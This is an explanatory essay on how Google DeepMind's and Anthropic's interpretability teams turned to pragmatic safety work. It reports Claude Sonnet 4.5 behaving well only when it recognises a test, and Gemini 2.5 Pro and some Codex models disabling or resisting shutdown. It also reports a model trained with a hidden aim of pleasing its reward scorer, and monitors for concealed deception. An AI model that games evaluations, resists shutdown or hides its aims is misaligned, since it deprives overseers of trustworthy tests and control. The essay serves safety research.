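Nanda's team at Google DeepMind no longer aims to reverse engineer models completely. In December 2025 the team urged other researchers to join them in what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now choose a problem that matters for the safety of very advanced AI, find a similar task on existing models, and try the simplest methods first. They judge whether they have learned anything useful by their success on the task.

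Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Lindsey's team subtracted the model's activations on a prompt that implied a real user from those on a prompt that implied a test, then removed the resulting direction from the model's internal state as it worked. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

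The researchers understood almost nothing about the rest of the network, but they didn't need to in order to test whether the 0% rate of misbehaviour was trustworthy. Their experiment is good evidence that it wasn't. It is weaker evidence about the true rate, because the method only partly suppressed the model's awareness of tests. The direction might also have contained some concept that encourages bad behaviour, although Google DeepMind thinks this unlikely. The result also depended on which direction the researchers chose. Several other directions completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave, and a team that had tried only those might have declared the model safe.

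The team's own work on sparse autoencoders was disappointing. Producing them for the Gemma 2 models took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as training GPT-3. Nanda recounts in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the researchers spent the first half of 2024 improving how well the autoencoders copied activations and learned little about whether they were useful. The team got clearer results when it turned to practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simple probes and steering work better when a researcher already knows which concept to look for.

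In another case, researchers explained a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, faced with a shutdown before it could finish a series of mathematics problems, sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found confusion over two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. The explanation is convincing for Gemini in that test, but it doesn't extend to all models. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

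Tasks like these can test understanding as well as control. In an earlier auditing game, Anthropic trained a model with the hidden aim of pleasing the system that scores answers during training, which produced 52 odd behaviours. Four teams that didn't know about the aim received the model and some of its training data, and had to explain what caused one of the behaviours. Nanda told Wiblin that teams with sparse autoencoders won. Google DeepMind admires the experiment but points out that the training data contained some obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated search. An investigator of a real model might have no such documents to find.

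Google DeepMind thinks complete reverse engineering is still far off because the errors of sparse autoencoders show no sign of disappearing, long sequences of steps are difficult to trace, and models designed to be readable remain too expensive to build at the largest sizes. The team suspects that a network has some legible structure, which accounts for the main influences on its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect its performance. Most successes so far have come from the legible part. The team is willing to ignore the tail or look for limits on how much it can matter. Nobody could support Olah's claim while ignoring the tail, though, because it could contain a harmful mechanism.

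The team asked itself, "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" and answered "in a strictly technical sense yes", because it had given up on complete reverse engineering. But it felt great about its chances of making advanced AI safer. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda said he doesn't expect any method, inside or outside interpretability, to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. He prefers several imperfect safeguards, and thinks understanding 90% of a model would be very valuable as one of them. Safeguards can fail together, however, since a model that recognises tests could defeat several of them.

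Critics worry about how the pragmatic programme measures success. Google DeepMind itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now", which would score perfectly on an easy test but miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for such failures, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility* objects that the team never explains how to tell when a task no longer resembles the real problem. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once a field rewards both understanding and better scores, researchers pursue the scores at the expense of understanding. This can happen in ambitious research too. In its sparse autoencoder work, Nanda's team spent months improving a score without knowing what it meant.

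### What Anthropic changed

In December 2026 Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. Its interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to divide networks into understandable components and describe how they interact. Over the previous year, the team had turned to work with quicker benefits, mainly detecting misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

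One reason to understand a model is to investigate incidents like the recent break-ins. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking at the time, or which details of the situation led it to act. They also have to explain the causes in a way the public can follow. For this they need a good account of a few particular decisions, but they don't need to understand neurons that played no part in those decisions.

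A monitor can also be useful with far less than full coverage if the behaviour it looks for recurs. A monitor that detects only half of a model's attempts to hide something will almost certainly catch at least one of ten attempts if its misses are independent. The developers can then investigate and correct the problem. But if the first attempt does irreversible damage, the monitor has only a 50% chance of catching it in time.

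The team has kept part of its older aim. It still does basic research on how models think and how they apply what they learn in training to new situations, and some of this research looks at levels other than individual components. Lindsey also wants to anticipate how future training will affect a model's behaviour, which requires more than explaining incidents one by one. The announcement is not strong evidence that the older aim was hopeless, because urgency could justify the change of priorities even if full understanding were eventually possible.

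Lindsey's approach also differs somewhat from Nanda's. According to Google DeepMind, he finds measurable tasks useful for checking a final result but not particularly helpful while working towards it. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when his team wondered what would happen if the model believed it was talking to real users.

### Predicting thoughts in advance

In the October 2026 debate over Cammarata's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky set a higher standard, which was to understand a model in enough detail to predict its thoughts. Explaining a thought afterwards is easier, because the researcher already knows what needs explaining and can look for parts of the model that fit. A prediction is a better test of understanding because it can turn out to be wrong. If the first serious failure of a very capable AI leaves nobody able to correct it, only knowledge that allows prediction helps.

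If understanding a model means predicting exactly what it will do, people cannot understand a system that thinks better than they do. Deep Blue's engineers, for example, could not predict its chess moves. But people might still be able to predict what kinds of consideration a model will take into account and which aims it will pursue.

Such predictions are already possible in narrow cases, as with the circuit behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's invented citation. Google DeepMind also suggests that researchers test an explanation by finding a small change to the prompt that alters the model's behaviour as they predict. The experiment on Gemini's resistance to shutdown passed a test like this. Yudkowsky's standard is much broader because it would require successful predictions in situations the researchers didn't choose, possibly including ones the model itself brings about.

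This standard doesn't correspond to any particular share of a model's components. People could label every neuron and still be surprised by how the neurons interact. They could also discover a few general principles that let them predict the model well without examining most neurons. Nobody has found such principles for a large language model, though researchers looking for other levels of description are partly trying to.

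### Disagreements about fact and about purpose

Research could settle some of these disagreements. Gao thinks that people may eventually understand most of a network, while Google DeepMind's team has seen little progress on the messy part. If a method scored well on Gao's strictest tests, even for a model as small as GPT-1, the team would have good reason to reconsider. If the scores stayed at zero for another five years, Gao's position would look much weaker. They also disagree about how well simple methods will work on future models, which researchers can test whenever a stronger model appears.

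How much time is available is also a factual question. Google DeepMind's team thinks very advanced AI could plausibly be only two to five years away, so it particularly values work that would produce results by then. But it would prefer work with regular feedback even if such AI were 20 years away, so longer timelines alone would not make it return to its old programme.

People also differ on what the research is for. Nanda describes his change of mind as a move from a low chance of an incredibly big deal to a high chance of a medium-sized one. In an invented example, an ambitious programme with a 10% chance of removing 90% of the danger from AI would remove slightly more danger on average than a pragmatic one with an 80% chance of removing 10% (9% against 8%). If the ambitious programme had only a 5% chance of success, the pragmatic one would be clearly better. People who agree on these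 numbers may still choose differently. Someone who thinks the danger must be reduced to almost nothing will not be satisfied with the pragmatic programme, because even if it succeeds, 90% of the danger is left.

The two kinds of disagreement are easily mixed up, as they were in a discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One commenter complained that much of the AI safety field had become "marginalist", content with small improvements and no longer trying to solve the whole problem. The commenter added that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their discoveries around what would be useful within ten years. Another person replied that many researchers believe small improvements can greatly reduce the risk, and that most progress in the world happens that way. This person was answering a complaint about a lack of ambition with a factual claim that deep understanding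 may not be necessary.

The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest, and they mainly disagree about what new researchers should work on. Google DeepMind's team calls complete reverse engineering one bet among several and doesn't want it to stop. The commenter who thought Gao's goal unattainable still wanted most of the work to continue.
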